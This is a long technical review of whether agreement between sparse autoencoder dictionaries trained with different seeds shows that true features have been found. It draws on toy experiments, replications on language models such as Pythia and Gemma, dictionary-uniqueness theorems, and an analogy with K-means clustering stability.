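Dead units, another of the team's signals, are a further check on dictionary size. Among the settings with no dead units, the largest dictionary with the largest penalty had 512 elements and $\alpha = 0.177$, which is within the range of good recovery. Huben read a penalty of 0.18 from the agreement map, presumably the same value on the grid. On his reading, then, the two signals gave the same penalty but different sizes, and the size from dead units was correct. Choosing the penalty by agreement and the size by dead units would therefore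 have worked on this data.

Reconstruction error could also help, since omitted features leave part of the data unexplained. A researcher at Anthropic commented that his group saw clear elbows in the loss on synthetic data, beyond which larger dictionaries helped little. They had found no elbows on real data.

The results from varying the penalty $\alpha$ are the better evidence for the agreement criterion. When $\alpha$ was far too low or far too high, the SAE did not recover the true features, and the team reports that dictionaries trained at those values agreed less. This supports the premise that wrong dictionaries differ from one another when the errors come from a badly chosen penalty. At good settings, however, the toy data left almost no false elements that could recur, so the experiment could not measure what share of false elements is systematic. That share limits how strongly a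 match between dictionaries supports a feature being true.

### Doubts about the data

Readers of the report questioned how closely the toy data resembled a real network's activations. One research group wanted more justification for the assumptions behind the data and suggested examining the distribution of real activations to see where those assumptions failed. The Conjecture team thought this was a good idea.

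Two readers thought that twice as many features as dimensions was too few. The interference in the data bears them out. An inactive feature's dot product with an activation vector comes from the five or so active features, each of which contributes its strength times a random cosine. The sum has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{256}} \approx 0.08,$$

compared with an average strength of 0.5 for a feature that is active. An SAE could easily tell an active feature from an inactive one. A team member agreed that real networks have much stronger interference and that this probably explained a lot of the mismatch with the language-model results. One of the critics had also worried that the features would fall into opposite pairs, which interfere little, but withdrew the point because random sampling does not produce such pairs.

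The feature strengths were also unrealistically uniform. Every feature ranged between 0 and 1, whereas in a network some features may be consistently much stronger than others. When asked about this, a team member said there was "no principled reason" for the choice and suggested letting typical strengths decay from feature to feature. Weak features, like rare ones, matter to the agreement criterion because they contribute little to the loss, so a small dictionary may omit them.

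The reader who asked about the strengths also asked why the team had placed the features at random instead of training a small network to compress them and using the arrangement it found. The team replied that random directions in 256 dimensions are already about as far apart as a network would place them, so the extra training did not seem worth the effort. The reader also proposed a harder test, in which the SAE has to recover features from the activations of a network that computes with them in superposition. The team liked this as a middle ground between toy data and language models. In a later comment, a team member was less confident in the original method because it might lose some of the "naturalness" of learned representations.

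The correlations need the closest scrutiny because an SAE is prone to merge correlated features. A reader pointed out, and the team confirmed, that the procedure correlated only the probabilities of features being active. Once those probabilities are fixed for a given vector, each feature is active or inactive independently of the others.

The features are independent if their probabilities are fixed for the whole dataset, but they still have a slight tendency to occur together if the probabilities change from one vector to the next. Suppose that each feature's probability varies uniformly between zero and twice its mean. Even if the probabilities of two features always rise and fall together, the two are active at once only a third more often than independent features would be. In the example with two features and one unit, this raises $q$ from 0.0002 to 0.00027, and the best angle stays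 close to one degree, compared with 28 degrees in the strongly correlated case. An SAE would therefore gain almost nothing by merging features in such data.

The averages would also hide a failure that affected only a few features. In a later discussion, a researcher asked what would happen to features that nearly always occur together, and noted that most of the scores in the Conjecture report were averages over all features. If ten of the 512 true features had a cosine of only 0.71 with their nearest dictionary element and the rest had a cosine of 1, the MMCS would still be 0.994. Logan Riggs agreed that one would have to build specific correlations into the data and then look at the correlated features separately.

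### The update of early 2023

In their slides, Sharkey and colleagues answered the objection about the number of features. They kept 512 true features but now used 64 dimensions, so there were eight times as many features as dimensions. They also replaced the exponential decay of feature frequencies with a power law, under which the frequencies of rarer features fall off more gradually.

The smaller space makes the problem much harder. If about five features were active at a time, as before, the interference on an inactive feature would have a standard deviation of 0.16, twice the earlier value. The true features are also closer to each other. The cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest neighbour among the other 511 is about 0.37 in 64 dimensions, compared with about 0.19 in 256. A dictionary of 512 random directions in 64 dimensions would also get an MMCS of roughly 0.37.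 The dictionary with only the more common half of the features would now have a recovery score of about 0.68, which makes the omission harder to detect even when the true features are known.

Sharkey and colleagues again mapped recovery, dead units and agreement over the grid of settings. The maps from the toy data and from a very small language model looked much more alike than in the first report. It is hard to tell which change to the toy data contributed, because the team changed the number of dimensions and the frequencies together and also switched to a smaller language model. Their list of next steps included tests with more than eight times as many features as dimensions.

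### The replication and the diagonal bands

In *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (June 2023), Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs repeated the toy experiments. They published their code, which mattered because the original code was proprietary. They compared their maps with the originals for recovery, number of dead units, and agreement with larger dictionaries at the same penalty. They also mention replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Their own replication was not entirely independent of the original work, because Lee Sharkey answered their questions and some of the data-generating code came from Pierre Peigné, who had worked on better initialisations for the same method.

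The boundary beyond which the penalty was too strong ran diagonally across the maps, which had puzzled readers since the first report. The division by dictionary size caused this, and one reader had suspected such a division from the maps alone. Adding useless elements to a dictionary does not change how much the useful ones reduce the error, so it should not change the penalty at which the SAE stops using them.

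The Conjecture team defended averaging the activations as a practical way to keep the sparsity term from changing wildly relative to the reconstruction term when the dictionary size changed. In a sparse dictionary, averaging has the opposite effect. If two dictionaries of different sizes both contain the true features, about five units are active in each, so the sum of the activations is the same and only the average changes.

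Cunningham and Riggs had also divided by the dictionary size, and their maps showed the same diagonal. Their next post, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, credits Huben with a diagram showing that the bands followed a constant ratio of dictionary size to coefficient. Once they removed the division, the bands became vertical. The episode illustrates, on a small scale, a problem with the agreement criterion. Two teams with separate code got the same diagonal because they had made the same design choice, and they could not have learned this from the match alone.

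The division may also partly explain the plateau in recovery on the original maps, from one to eight times the true size. At a fixed $\alpha$, an eightfold increase in size lowers the penalty's weight $\beta$ by a factor of eight. The good range of $\beta$ at the correct size spanned a factor of ten, so a $\beta$ that started near the top of that range would have stayed within it. The slow decline in recovery would then partly reflect the weakening penalty, and larger dictionaries might do better with a constant penalty.

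The effect causes more difficulty for agreement, because each comparison paired dictionaries with the same $\alpha$ and therefore different values of $\beta$. The table shows the weights for two coefficients, both of which are within the good range when the dictionary is the correct size.

| Dictionary size | $\beta$ at $\alpha = 0.03$ | $\beta$ at $\alpha = 0.18$ |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
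| 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.045 |
| 2,048 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| 4,096 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

If the good range of $\beta$, 0.015 to 0.15, is about the same at every size, then only the largest of these dictionaries falls outside it at $\alpha = 0.18$, but all the larger ones do at $\alpha = 0.03$. A dictionary of 512 elements trained with $\alpha = 0.03$ could therefore recover the true features and still get a low agreement score, because the dictionaries it was compared with had too weak a penalty. Agreement on the original map would then be highest for coefficients near the top of the good range, which is where Huben found it.

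## Applying the criterion to language-model activations

The Conjecture team first tried the agreement criterion on a language model in December 2022, alongside the toy tests. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes a six-layer transformer that the team trained on Wikipedia text, with a 256-dimensional residual stream (the vector that passes from layer to layer). The team took activations from the hidden units of the model's MLPs, the feed-forward blocks in each layer, and trained dictionaries on them over a grid of sizes and sparsity coefficients. If the toy data resembled real activations, the maps of the signals should have looked similar for both.

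The results on language-model activations looked quite different from those on toy data. Agreement was low across the whole grid, so dictionaries of different sizes often contained different elements. A faint "finger" of higher agreement appeared, as it had on toy data, but the team could not tell whether it ended within the grid or continued to larger dictionaries. The other signals conflicted. No units died even in the largest dictionaries, which on toy data would mean that the dictionaries were still too small. This implied more than 100,000 features, but the loss had a flat region at around 32,000 elements. In a later comment under the Conjecture report, Sharkey regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 because many people had read too much into it.

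The team listed several possible reasons for the mismatch. The dictionaries may have been too small or insufficiently trained, in which case a bigger experiment could still produce a clear peak. The toy data may also have been too easy, since it had only twice as many features as dimensions, contained no noise, and used directions with negative components, although MLP activations are usually positive. The criterion might then still work on real activations, but the toy tests would be weak evidence for it. Finally, the language model may have no consistent feature directions. Two dictionaries could then differ however long they were trained, because there would be no single dictionary to find. The team proposed adding noise to the toy data, or jitter to its feature directions, to see which change reproduced the language-model maps.

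### Two smaller models

In early 2023, Sharkey and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, keeping the six layers but reducing the residual stream to 16 dimensions. They trained dictionaries on the 64 MLP units of the third layer, and the maps now looked much more like those from toy data. They suspected that severe undertraining had caused the earlier mismatch. They very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per MLP unit.

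The smaller model probably made training easier, but it also raised the chance level from about 0.2 to about 0.4 for dictionaries of 1,024 elements. Raw agreement scores from the two models are therefore not directly comparable.

Sharkey and colleagues also labelled a random sample of 31 dictionary elements by hand, using the text that activated each one most. Some had a clear theme, such as Greek letters or the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr". They marked six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, meaning that the element responded to unrelated things. Others also look polysemantic from their labels. One responded to the token "rational" and to words related to terrorism, and another to the word "parking" and the token "Im". So although the maps resembled the toy ones, many elements did not represent a single property.

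After their toy replication, Cunningham and Riggs tested a transformer with 32 residual dimensions and 128 MLP units per layer, trained on web text. In its second layer, small dictionaries agreed very well with larger ones, but average agreement fell as the dictionaries grew. When they plotted the MCS of each element separately, the distribution was bimodal, with one peak near 0.3 and another near 1. The fall in the average therefore does not necessarily mean that larger dictionaries fail to find consistent features.

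### Two groups of elements

The bimodal distribution changes what a low average means. Suppose a share $s$ of the elements have an MCS of about 1 and the rest have about 0.3. Then

$$\mathrm{MMCS} \approx s + 0.3\,(1-s).$$

When $s = 0.25$, a quarter of the dictionary's elements have nearly exact copies in the other dictionary, and the rest have no counterpart. The MMCS is 0.48, which could be misread as meaning that every element is roughly half right.

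Huben analysed these six dictionaries in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*. They ranged from 256 to 8,192 elements and had the same sparsity coefficient but different random starting weights. Over 90% of the elements in the 256-element dictionary recurred in a larger dictionary, but under 25% of those in the 4,096-element dictionary did. The number of recurring elements nevertheless rose with dictionary size, from at most 256 in the smallest dictionary to possibly as many as about 1,000 in the 4,096-element one.

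On these results, the agreement criterion would select the dictionary of 256 elements, although larger dictionaries contained more of the recurring directions. Huben had seen that the criterion also favoured small dictionaries in the toy results. Counting matches would avoid this error, but the count had not clearly levelled off, so it doesn't give an estimate of the number of features either.

To find out what the elements in the lower peak were, Huben compared their MCS values with those of randomly generated dictionaries of the same sizes. Below an MCS of 0.5, the learned and random histograms looked almost identical. Huben measured the difference with the earthmover distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved needed to turn one histogram into another. For dictionaries of 1,024 and 8,192 elements, the distance from the learned histogram to a random one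 was within a factor of two of the distance between two random ones. Doubling the size of the larger random dictionary changed the histogram more than replacing random elements with learned ones.

Low scores are therefore to be expected from elements unrelated to anything in the larger dictionary. Huben suggested that the elements could belong to dead units, fit noise, or be meaningful features that the larger dictionary had missed, but had no evidence to favour one explanation. Cunningham and Riggs did observe that many of the unmatched elements were never active, which supports the dead-unit explanation. A dead unit stays near its random starting direction, whereas an element that training has fitted to real activations should tend to lie where those activations are. Two unrelated fitted elements would then probably be somewhat closer to each other than two random directions are.

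Huben also compared the elements of one dictionary with those of two larger ones. An element with a close match in one of the larger dictionaries usually had a close match in the other, and an element without a match in one usually lacked it in both. If false elements often matched by accident, many would match only one of the larger dictionaries. Few elements did, which suggests that accidental recurrence, the quantity $r$ in the earlier calculation, was rare. The comparison does not show how common systematic errors were.

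### Accepting single elements

The bimodal distribution made it natural to apply the agreement test to single elements. With peaks at 0.3 and 1, almost any cutoff between them gives nearly the same list of good elements, whereas a distribution with one broad peak has no obvious cutoff. Bimodality also seemed to make the choice of dictionary size less important. A researcher could train a dictionary with far too many elements and keep only those that recur, without knowing how many features the layer contains.

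However, accepting an element because it recurs requires knowing how often recurring elements are false. Nobody could measure that rate for the transformer, which has no known $F$, and the toy experiments of 2022 provided no rate that could be applied to it.

Cunningham and Riggs instead read the text that activated the recurring elements. They found clear themes among them, including one element that responded to letters used as variables in equations. They said they could draw no significant conclusion until they had compared these elements with individual neurons and with the output of simpler methods. Some systematic errors would also produce clear themes. If an element merges two features that usually appear together, the texts that activate it will look coherent, and so will the texts that activate its copy in another run.

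*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an encoder direction that recurred across random seeds, though attempts to interpret it failed. Over half the units in the post's SAE were active on fewer than one input in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare units shared this encoder direction, although their decoder directions differed, and a single input activated 95% of them. The post took the recurrence as a sign that the direction was true of the language model and "not just an autoencoder artifact". The recurrence does rule out an accident of one seed, but not an effect of the autoencoder's design, because every run used the same design.

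*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) replaces the single comparison with a rate. It trains $N+1$ SAEs that differ only in their random seeds and picks one as the anchor. An anchor element counts as found in another run if that run has an element with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. If this happens in $X$ of the $N$ other runs, the estimated reappearance probability is $X/N$. This distinguishes elements that recur in half the runs from those that recur in all or none, but it cannot distinguish true features from systematic errors, however large $N$ is.

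### When to stop training

If undertraining caused the low agreement found in 2022, agreement should rise with more training. It did rise in the 2023 replication, but so slowly that it was unclear whether the dictionaries would ever converge.

Liu followed the process for much longer on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss settled by epoch 20. Until then, agreement between TopK dictionaries from different seeds was indistinguishable from that of random dictionaries. Agreement then climbed for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at the value mentioned earlier, 0.73, which is 2.44 times chance.

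Anyone who stopped training when the loss stopped falling would have found two dictionaries with nothing in common, and might have concluded that the network had no consistent features. Liu's result makes undertraining a plausible explanation for much of the disagreement in the early experiments. Longer training may not be enough, however, because agreement stopped well short of 1. The chance level here is $0.73/2.44 \approx 0.30$. If every element either matches exactly or agrees only at chance, about 61% have a match. The same average could also come from elements that all match moderately well, in which case no two runs would agree closely on any element.

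Liu found the same lag in three language models of the Pythia family. For layer 21 of the largest, Pythia-410M, Liu varied the ratio of dictionary size to the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions they occupy. With enough training, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance at every ratio from 1.3 to 10, and its apparent dependence on a threshold ratio disappeared.

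This affects the choice of dictionary size. If dictionaries of some sizes need more training to settle, a map made after a fixed amount of training may peak at the sizes that settle fastest. With enough training, that peak may mostly disappear. In Liu's sweep, agreement relative to chance was almost the same for dictionaries whose sizes differed by nearly a factor of eight.

For a dictionary of 8,192 elements in Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, 4.5 times chance is an MMCS of only about 0.54. The higher multiple on Pythia therefore does not mean that its dictionaries agreed better than the arithmetic model's.

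Two dictionaries may also agree on directions before their units behave alike. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes cases with limited compute in which reconstruction looked converged while the similarity of decoder directions was within 1.5% of its chance level. Longer training made the directions more similar, but the similarity of the SAEs' activations and functional effects lagged behind. If a researcher stops training once the directions agree, the two dictionaries may still represent the same input differently.

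### Agreement produced by the training procedure

In Liu's study, the highest agreement on the arithmetic model came from resampling, which gives dead units new weights during training so that they can start learning again. With resampling, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, before the loss had settled, then decayed and ended below the level of runs without resampling. The peak was higher than the 0.73 that ordinary training eventually reached. Two dictionaries would score 0.888 if 84% of their elements were identical and the rest were random.

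Liu calls this a "phantom consistency artifact" of the training dynamics. It could arise from resampling, which in a common version points each dead unit towards an input that the SAE currently reconstructs badly. Early in training, runs on the same data with different seeds probably reconstruct many of the same inputs badly, so they would insert similar directions at about the same time. The arithmetic task makes such coincidences more likely because it has only $113^2 = 12{,}769$ different pairs of numbers.

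An input is a sum of several features, so a direction copied from an input usually won't match any one feature exactly. If two runs replace a dead unit with a copy of the same input, they agree perfectly on that direction, but only because of the replacement rule, since training hasn't yet had time to fit the new units to the data.

The later decay in agreement shows that the earlier agreement was an artefact. If the runs had agreed because they had found the best directions for the data, further training on that data should not have moved them apart. Anyone using agreement as a stopping rule would have ended training at epoch 10, when the score was most misleading.

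Some changes to the procedure raise agreement permanently, so agreement does not decay later and reveal their effect. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each encoder direction to its decoder direction by fixing their dot product at 1. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 elements, this made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training. The method restricts the weights that training can reach, which the paper describes as biasing training towards a more consistent solution. That solution may also be closer to the true features, since the constraint could be preventing some errors, but we would see the same increase in agreement even if it were not closer.

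### How much data agreement needs

Longer training usually also means more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched elements one-to-one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted an element as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. The table gives the percentage of shared elements for two SAE designs.

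| Language model | SAE design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28 | 41 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2 | 17 | 29 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24 | 29 | 32 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19 | 25 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1 | 9 | 18 |

The values in every row are still rising at 50 million, but reconstruction was nearly as good with the least data as with the most. For BatchTopK on Gemma, using the least data lowered the score by only 0.007, on a scale where 1 means that the language model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from its own activations. With that little data, only 2% of the elements matched the reference.

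Without the cosine cutoff, a much larger share of elements had the same partner in both matchings (67% for BatchTopK on Gemma at 5 million). This looser criterion can pair elements with nothing in common. In one moderately similar pair from a ReLU dictionary, the small-data element responded to medical topics such as cancer, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both elements responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

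It is less clear whether the additional data itself caused the improvement. Ghosh and colleagues report that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation once. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because with batches of 2,048, one pass takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million. If the runs with less data took fewer steps, the results don't show whether more data or more training caused the improvement.

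The runs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the three example pairs, the matched elements have the same unit number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). With independent starting weights and at least 16,384 units, matching numbers would be extremely rare. Runs from different seeds would probably agree less than the runs in the table.

Paulo and Belrose report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind used one random seed to initialise every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. They conclude that another group's success in matching features between these SAEs on adjacent layers probably depended on the shared starting weights.

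Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grows, SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of it and on all of it converge to the same directions. They assume that training finds the minimum of the loss and that every minimum has the same directions, up to order. They do not assume that those directions are the true features, so the theorem also holds if the minimum is a false dictionary.

### Larger language models

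Paulo and Belrose tested agreement after far more training than the early experiments had used. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 elements on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. The runs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed for their starting weights. Two runs shared 42% of their elements by the criterion that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted, with a cutoff of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. The share was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 elements trained on Llama 3 8B.

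The distribution of similarities on Pythia again had two peaks. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the elements in an average dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every element had an independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other dictionaries, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have had no match. So elements differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, as Huben's comparison of two larger dictionaries had suggested.

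How often an element is active explains part of this difference. The most frequently active elements tended to recur in all eight other runs, and the least frequently active in none. However, many unmatched elements were active more often than the average element that always recurred. A filter based on recurrence will therefore remove many rare features, if the rare elements are features.

Some elements found in only one run appear to be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had one language model write an explanation of each element and then use it to predict which texts would activate the element. Elements that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average, which modestly supports using recurrence as a filter. But many elements found in only one run also had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its explanation gave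 correct predictions on 86.5% of examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Its closest available match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

Agreement fell as the dictionary grew and as more units were active, and it rose with training time. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work that found over 90% agreement for smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2. The 30% figure therefore applies to one design, size and amount of training, and does not measure the share of features in Llama that are real.

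In the January 2025 version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose suggested that SAEs diverge as they get larger, and attributed the disagreement to the many local minima of the loss. But in Liu's sweep on Pythia-410M, differences between dictionary sizes largely vanished with enough training, so larger dictionaries may simply need to be trained for longer. Still, nobody has reported a large dictionary for a language model that different seeds reproduce in full.

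Given these results, the 2022 rule is of little use for choosing dictionary settings. On language models, agreement tends to be highest for small dictionaries, which may omit most of the features, and at any given size it can rise or fall with training time and procedure. If agreement stays low, the settings may be poor or there may be no single right dictionary, and the rule gives no way to tell which. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the second explanation, and regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of several that the same data allows.

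## Is there only one right dictionary?

Persistent disagreement between SAEs could mean that a language model has no single right dictionary. But "right" can refer to the dictionary that generated the data or to the one that training aims at, and the agreement criterion needs these to be the same. That requires three separate claims:

- Only one sparse dictionary could have generated the data.
- The training loss has only one best dictionary.
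- The best dictionary for the loss is the one that generated the data.

Agreement between runs bears directly only on whether the loss has one best dictionary. In the following example it does, and that dictionary is false. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular true features, and suppose that $f_2$, the child, occurs only together with $f_1$, the parent, at any strength up to the parent's. Let $g = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ be the direction halfway between them. Then, for instance,

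$$0.8 f_1 + 0.5 f_2 = 0.3 f_1 + 0.71\, g.$$

The true dictionary $\{f_1, f_2\}$ and the false one $\{f_1, g\}$ both reconstruct this input exactly with two active units, so counting active units can't distinguish them. The L1 penalty favors the false dictionary, whose activations sum to 1.01, compared with 1.30 for the true one. Of all two-element dictionaries that reconstruct such data exactly with non-negative activations, $\{f_1, g\}$ has the lowest penalty. If the penalty is weak enough to keep reconstruction nearly exact, every successful run would learn something close to $g$, which is 45 degrees away from $f_2$, so the runs would agree almost perfectly on a false element.

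### When the data allow only one dictionary

Mathematicians studied whether sparse dictionaries are unique well before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, considered noiseless data $x = Fs$ in which at most $k$ of the $h$ features are active at once. Their main requirement is the spark condition, under which no two different vectors $s$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries produce the same $x$. When $h$ is at least $2k$, this is equivalent to any $2k$ columns of $F$ being linearly independent, so the data need at least $2k$ dimensions. *Position* (2025) cites the same condition as a reason to expect consistent SAE features.

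They proved that, given enough varied samples, any dictionary of $h$ elements that reconstructs the data exactly with at most $k$ active elements per sample equals $F$, up to the order and scale of its columns. They assumed the spark condition only for $F$.

The case $k = 2$ shows the idea of the proof. Inputs that combine $f_1$ and $f_2$ lie in a plane. Each of these inputs must also be a combination of two elements of any rival dictionary, which has only finitely many pairs. With enough inputs in the plane, two that are not parallel must use the same pair, so that pair spans the plane. Every plane spanned by two elements of $F$ is therefore also spanned by two elements of the rival. The plane of $f_1$ and $f_2$ meets the plane of $f_1$ and $f_3$ in the line through $f_1$, so the rival must contain an element on that line. For larger $k$, a similar argument works down from $k$-dimensional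 subspaces to lines.

This takes a great many samples. If the strengths are random, it is enough to have $k+1$ samples of every possible combination of $k$ features, a total of

$$N = (k+1)\binom{h}{k}.$$

For 512 features with five active, Hillar and Sommer's number is about 1.7 trillion samples, while the 2022 toy data had about 15 million vectors. Their number is sufficient but probably far more than necessary, and computer experiments they cite succeeded with fewer samples. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved that a constant times $d \log d$ samples are enough if features are active independently and there are only as many features as dimensions, so their proof does not cover superposition.

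### Noise, missing combinations and surplus elements

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extended the result to noisy data. Suppose a dictionary reproduces the noiseless part of every sample to within an error $\varepsilon$, using at most $k$ elements per sample. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, each true feature $f_j$ has a matching dictionary element that, after rescaling, lies within $C\varepsilon$ of it. The constant $C$ depends on the features and the samples, and grows when the subspaces spanned by different feature combinations meet at small angles.

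The limit on $\varepsilon$ is necessary. If each input contains one of several perpendicular features at strength 1, a dictionary can replace $f_1$ and $f_2$ with the single vector $(f_1 + f_2)/2$, which raises the error by 0.71 on inputs that contain either one. If we tolerate errors that large, we can no longer use the data to rule out the merger.

Garfinkle and Hillar also showed that the data need not contain every combination of features. Their sufficient conditions include that, for any two features $f_i$ and $f_j$, some combination contains $f_i$ without $f_j$. A child that never occurs without its parent violates this condition. Every subspace that contains the child also contains the parent, so intersecting these subspaces isolates at best the plane spanned by parent and child. The data can determine the parent's direction but not the child's, which is why $\{f_1, f_2\}$ and $\{f_1,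 g\}$ tied on the number of active units.

| Condition for uniqueness | 2022 toy data | Correlated or hierarchical features |
|---|---|---|
| Any $2k$ features are linearly independent | Met, because the directions were random | Unaffected |
| Each feature sometimes occurs without any given other | Met, because the features were nearly independent | Fails for a child that always needs its parent |
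| Strengths vary freely within a combination | Met | Fails if two strengths stay in proportion |
| Enough samples of enough combinations | Far fewer than the proofs require | Harder to meet, because some combinations are rare |

If the correlation is imperfect, the dictionary is still unique in principle. If the child occurs alone in one input in a thousand, those inputs rule out $g$, because the theorem limits the error on every sample. But an SAE minimises the average loss, and such rare inputs contribute little to it, so the SAE may still learn $g$.

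The theorem also covers dictionaries that are slightly too large. If the guarantee rests on combinations in which each feature appears $r$ times, a dictionary of $M$ elements must contain at least

$$h - (r-1)(M-h)$$

of the true features, up to the error above. With $h = 512$ and $r = 5$, a dictionary of 522 elements must contain at least 472 of them, but at 640 elements the guarantee is gone. The toy SAEs recovered nearly all features with up to 4,096 elements, so in practice recovery can extend well beyond what the theorem guarantees. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability with an unknown number of features, and what the data determine there is the *minimal* set of features that accounts for them.

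### What training minimises

Garfinkle and Hillar also proved that, under similar conditions but with more samples, minimizing the total number of active elements while keeping every error below a bound recovers the true dictionary, up to noise. All three claims hold together for this objective.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to reduce the average error, and many penalise the sum of the activations instead of the number that are nonzero. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses the SAE loss and concludes that SAEs generally do not fully recover the true features. However, it proves that the true features are the unique best solution when features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one, no two features have a positive dot product, and the SAE has the correct size.

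This exception is narrow. In $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ vectors can have no positive dot products with each other. The 2022 toy data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, which could meet this condition only if the features were opposite pairs along perpendicular axes. The team used random directions, and about half of the dot products between random directions are positive. The 2023 toy data had 512 features in 64 dimensions, too many to meet the condition. Inputs in the 2022 data also contained five features on average. The SAEs that recovered those features did so without this guarantee.

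A more recent result concerns agreement itself. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data produce nearly the same dictionary and the same activations, up to order and sign. They regard agreement in this sense as a prerequisite for recovering the true concepts. Their theorem says that two SAEs nearly agree if they meet these conditions:

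- Both reconstruct almost every input with a small error.
- Elements that are active on either of two randomly chosen inputs are close to perpendicular as a group, so that the length of a reconstruction stays close to the length of its vector of activations.
- No two elements always occur together, and the activations within each combination vary enough.

As the reconstruction error goes to zero, with the other quantities fixed, so does the difference between the two SAEs.

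The theorem and these conditions concern the learned dictionaries and their activations, not the true features. If the true features and their strengths met the same conditions, they could take the place of one of the SAEs, and the same reasoning should show that the other SAE recovers them. But the learned dictionaries can meet the conditions when the true one does not. For example, if two true features always occur together in fixed proportion, an SAE can represent them with a single merged element. Two SAEs that do this can meet all the conditions and so agree on the merged element.

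Current SAEs on language models are also far from zero error. Nelson and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M with a squared error of 0.166 on activation vectors scaled to length 1. After one-to-one matching, two runs had an average absolute cosine of 0.81. A version with a more powerful encoder lowered the error to 0.148, but agreement fell slightly, to 0.80, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising the new encoder. The theorem describes what happens as the error approaches zero, and at these error levels better reconstruction does not necessarily increase agreement.

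### The same rule for counting clusters

Statisticians had already tried a version of the agreement criterion on a simpler problem. The K-means algorithm divides data points into $K$ clusters by placing $K$ centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The user has to choose $K$, usually without knowing the true number of clusters. A popular rule is to repeat the clustering on different samples and choose the $K$ that gives the most stable result. The argument for it resembles the one for dictionaries. If $K$ is too small, the algorithm has to merge true clusters, and if $K$ is too large, it has to split them. Which clusters it merges or splits will supposedly vary from sample to sample.

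Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), analysed this rule for algorithms that find the best solution for their sample. They proved that with enough data the result is stable if the objective has a unique minimum, whether or not $K$ is right. The result is unstable if a symmetry of the data turns each best clustering into a different, equally good one. They conjectured that several minima always cause instability, and Simon (2007), in *Stability of Clustering*, gives this result for K-means. Rakhlin and Caponnetto, in *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, found that a unique minimum keeps K-means stable even if one replaces the entire sample.

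Three clusters and two centres are enough to see the problem. Suppose each cluster is tight and contains a third of the points. One centre has to serve two clusters. If these are a distance $D$ apart, the best place for it is halfway between them, so two thirds of the points lie at a distance of about $D/2$ from their centre, and the merger costs

$$\frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{D}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{D^2}{6}.$$

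If two of the clusters are 4 apart and the third is 6 from both, merging the close pair raises the loss by 2.7, while merging either of them with the third raises it by 6. With enough data, K-means merges the close pair every time, so the result is stable even though it has the wrong number of clusters.

If all three clusters are 6 apart, each of the three possible mergers adds 6 to the clustering error, so random variation in the sample determines which one is chosen. Two samples lead to the same merger only a third of the time. When they differ, they disagree about a third of the points even after the best relabelling of the clusters, so the average disagreement is 2/9. The stability rule therefore correctly rejects $K = 2$. But shortening one of the distances to 5.9 reduces the error added by that merger to 5.8, and with enough data the wrong answer, $K = 2$, is stable again.

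K-means can be stable even on data without clusters. For points spread evenly over an interval, the unique best solution for any $K$ is to cut the interval into $K$ equal parts, so K-means is stable for every $K$. This example is close to the control without sparse features that a reader of the Conjecture report had asked for.

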